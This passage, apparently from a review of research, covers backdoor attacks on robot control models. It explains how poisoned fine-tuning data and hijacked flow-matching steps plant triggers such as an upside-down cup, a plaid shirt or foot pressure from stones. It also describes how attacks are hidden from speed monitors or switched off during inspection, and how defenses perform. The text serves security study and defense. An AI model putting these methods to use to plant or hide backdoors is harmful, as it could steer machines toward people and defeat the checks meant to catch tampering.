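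In simulation, the attack had no clear advantage over visible triggers, probably because simulated lighting and camera angles vary less. On a set of long simulated tasks, the ACT model failed 51.7 percent of the time without the trigger and 45.7 percent with it, so the attack apparently did not work on those tasks.

Three standard defenses hardly affected the attack. Two of them focus on images, which the trigger doesn't alter. Checking the joint angles before each task might work better, since a company knows where its arm should start. A very small change in the angles would be harder to catch, but ordinary calibration errors might then activate the backdoor by accident and reveal it.

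Guo and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use for the method. Robot demonstrations are expensive to record, and their owner could include a secret starting position in the data. If another company's robot later behaved oddly from that position, the owner would have evidence that that company had used the recordings.

### Everyday objects and natural-looking movements

An, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker more control in *FlowHijack*. Their attacker takes a complete robot model, changes how it learns during fine-tuning and publishes the result as an improved version. The triggers are sights that might not arouse suspicion, such as an upside-down cup, an open drawer or a person in a plaid shirt.

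The attack targets models that use flow matching, which start with a random movement and gradually correct it. If the random starting value for one part of the movement is 2 centimeters and the right value is 10, the model learns to add 8 over the whole process. If the attacker wants 13 centimeters, the attack trains the model to work toward a total change of 11 when the trigger is present, but only during the first 40 percent of the process. The rest of the process smooths the movement as usual. On one group of simulated tasks, this caused failure in every triggered trial. When the researchers altered only the first 10 percent of the process, the failure rate was 24 percent.

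Another part of the training kept the size of the model's corrections close to normal. This made the simulated hand's speed look ordinary, whereas without it the hand moved in sudden bursts that a speed monitor could have detected. The published speeds are useful only for comparison, because a normal peak of 6 to 7 meters per second (more than 20 km/h) is implausible for a tabletop arm.

With everyday triggers, the version of the attack that slightly shifts the arm's path caused 64 to 100 percent of simulated tasks to fail. Without a trigger, the backdoored model's performance stayed within 3.4 points of the original model's. The backdoor responded to an upside-down cup in different places and at different sizes, but when the cup was upright or on its side, the task failed only about 10 percent of the time.

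A check that rejected movements ending more than 10 centimeters from the intended place reduced the attack success rate on one group of tasks only from 100 to 82 percent. The reduction was small because missing an object by a few centimeters is enough to make a task fail. Fine-tuning the model on clean demonstrations for 10,000 steps reduced the rate to 68 percent.

An and colleagues then tested the attack on a real Franka arm with ten tabletop tasks, each with ten demonstrations. They report that the backdoored models worked well normally but consistently failed when the trigger was present. In one of the two cases they describe in detail, a white bag in the background made the arm stop short of an ink bottle and close its gripper on nothing.

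They chose visual triggers partly because they think small changes in wording have little effect on these models. An unpoisoned π0 model opened a drawer as usual when they added "with cup" to the instruction, and it still put a bowl on a plate when they deleted the word "bowl". But *AttackVLA* found that a trigger word worked better than an object, including on the closely related π0-fast. The two findings are compatible because poisoned demonstrations can train a model to react to a word that an unpoisoned model would ignore.

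A backdoor would be even harder to find if the attacker could switch it off during an inspection. Syeda and Elmahallawy studied backdoors that can be switched off. If an accident investigator recreated the scene with the trigger in place but the backdoor off, the robot would behave normally, and the investigator might wrongly rule out an attack.

### Legged robots, ROS 2 and adapters

A robot can also sense a trigger through its feet. *STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) simulated a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot, in a room with a green ball and a blue cylinder that stood for a person. The trigger was the pattern of pressure on the robot's feet as it crossed a patch of small stones. The attacker can place the stones and poison the data used to fine-tune the robot's planning model. The attacker wants the planner to send the robot toward the cylinder after it crosses the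 stones.

A walking robot produces irregular pressure all the time, for instance when it starts, stops or bumps into a wall. The researchers therefore included such events in the training data, labeled with normal behavior. In the final test, the planner behaved normally on 98.75 percent of clean examples and on 92.5 percent of those with harmless bumps. It chose the attacker's behavior on 76.25 percent of examples with the stones.

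These percentages are based on the planner's answers to recorded examples, so they don't measure how often a robot would reach the cylinder, even in simulation. The 7.5 percent of harmless bumps that set off the backdoor could also expose it. A robot that had 20 such bumps a day would head for a person by mistake once or twice a day.

The simulated robot ran on ROS 2, a common framework in which separate programs control a robot by exchanging messages. The planning model proposed a destination, and a second program checked it, worked out a path and sent the motor commands. The backdoored planner only had to send a destination that the rest of the system would accept, so the attack didn't change the second program, the motor controller or ROS 2.

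An attacker could probably deliver a backdoor to such a system in an adapter. An and colleagues trained their backdoors with the adapter method LoRA, and Li and colleagues found that both their attack and normal performance improved as they made the adapter larger. A robot maker could download an adapter for "better grasping" and send the backdoored model's commands through unmodified ROS 2 programs. These programs are also a good place for a defense. A check that rejected any destination within a meter of a person would work even if the planner had a backdoor, as long as the check didn't rely on the same model to find the person.

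### What the tests show about injury

These experiments provide good evidence for two of the four conditions for an injury. Attackers can change a model's output on a physical machine, and the changed output can move the machine. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether an independent safeguard would stop the movement, and none put a person in the machine's path. The machines hit boxes, trees and a bin, or failed to pick something up.

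The low speeds also limit what the vehicle results show. The damage a collision can do depends on kinetic energy, which is about 0.04 joules for a one-kilogram robot at 1 km/h and about 145,000 joules for a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h. Higher speed also leaves less time to recognize a trigger. If a camera can recognize one over the last 10 meters, the robot has 36 seconds to do so and the car has 0.7 seconds. The commercial vehicle missed the picture in two of its ten runs, and a faster vehicle might miss it more often.

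A high attack success rate on a robot arm doesn't necessarily mean that the attack is dangerous, because missing an ink bottle and hitting someone in the face both count as one failed task. The attack that made a Franka arm carry out the attacker's chosen task is more worrying than attacks that only make an arm fail, even though it succeeded less often, because an attacker could choose a harmful task. None of these studies tested whether force limits or an emergency stop would have prevented harm.

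Some of the results suggest that ordinary precautions would not be enough. Most of the backdoored robot arms did their normal work nearly as well as arms without backdoors, so a company that tested only normal performance would probably accept them. Some triggers, such as mud and open drawers, can occur without an attacker's help. A plaid shirt or a watch is a more dangerous trigger, because the model then misbehaves when a person is nearby.

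A more informative experiment would run a clean and a backdoored model on the same machine, at working speed, with a crash-test dummy in the machine's path and the normal safeguards switched on. It would also need many more triggered runs than the ten on the commercial vehicle. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a safeguard fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 triggered runs would take about 3,000 such runs without a failure.
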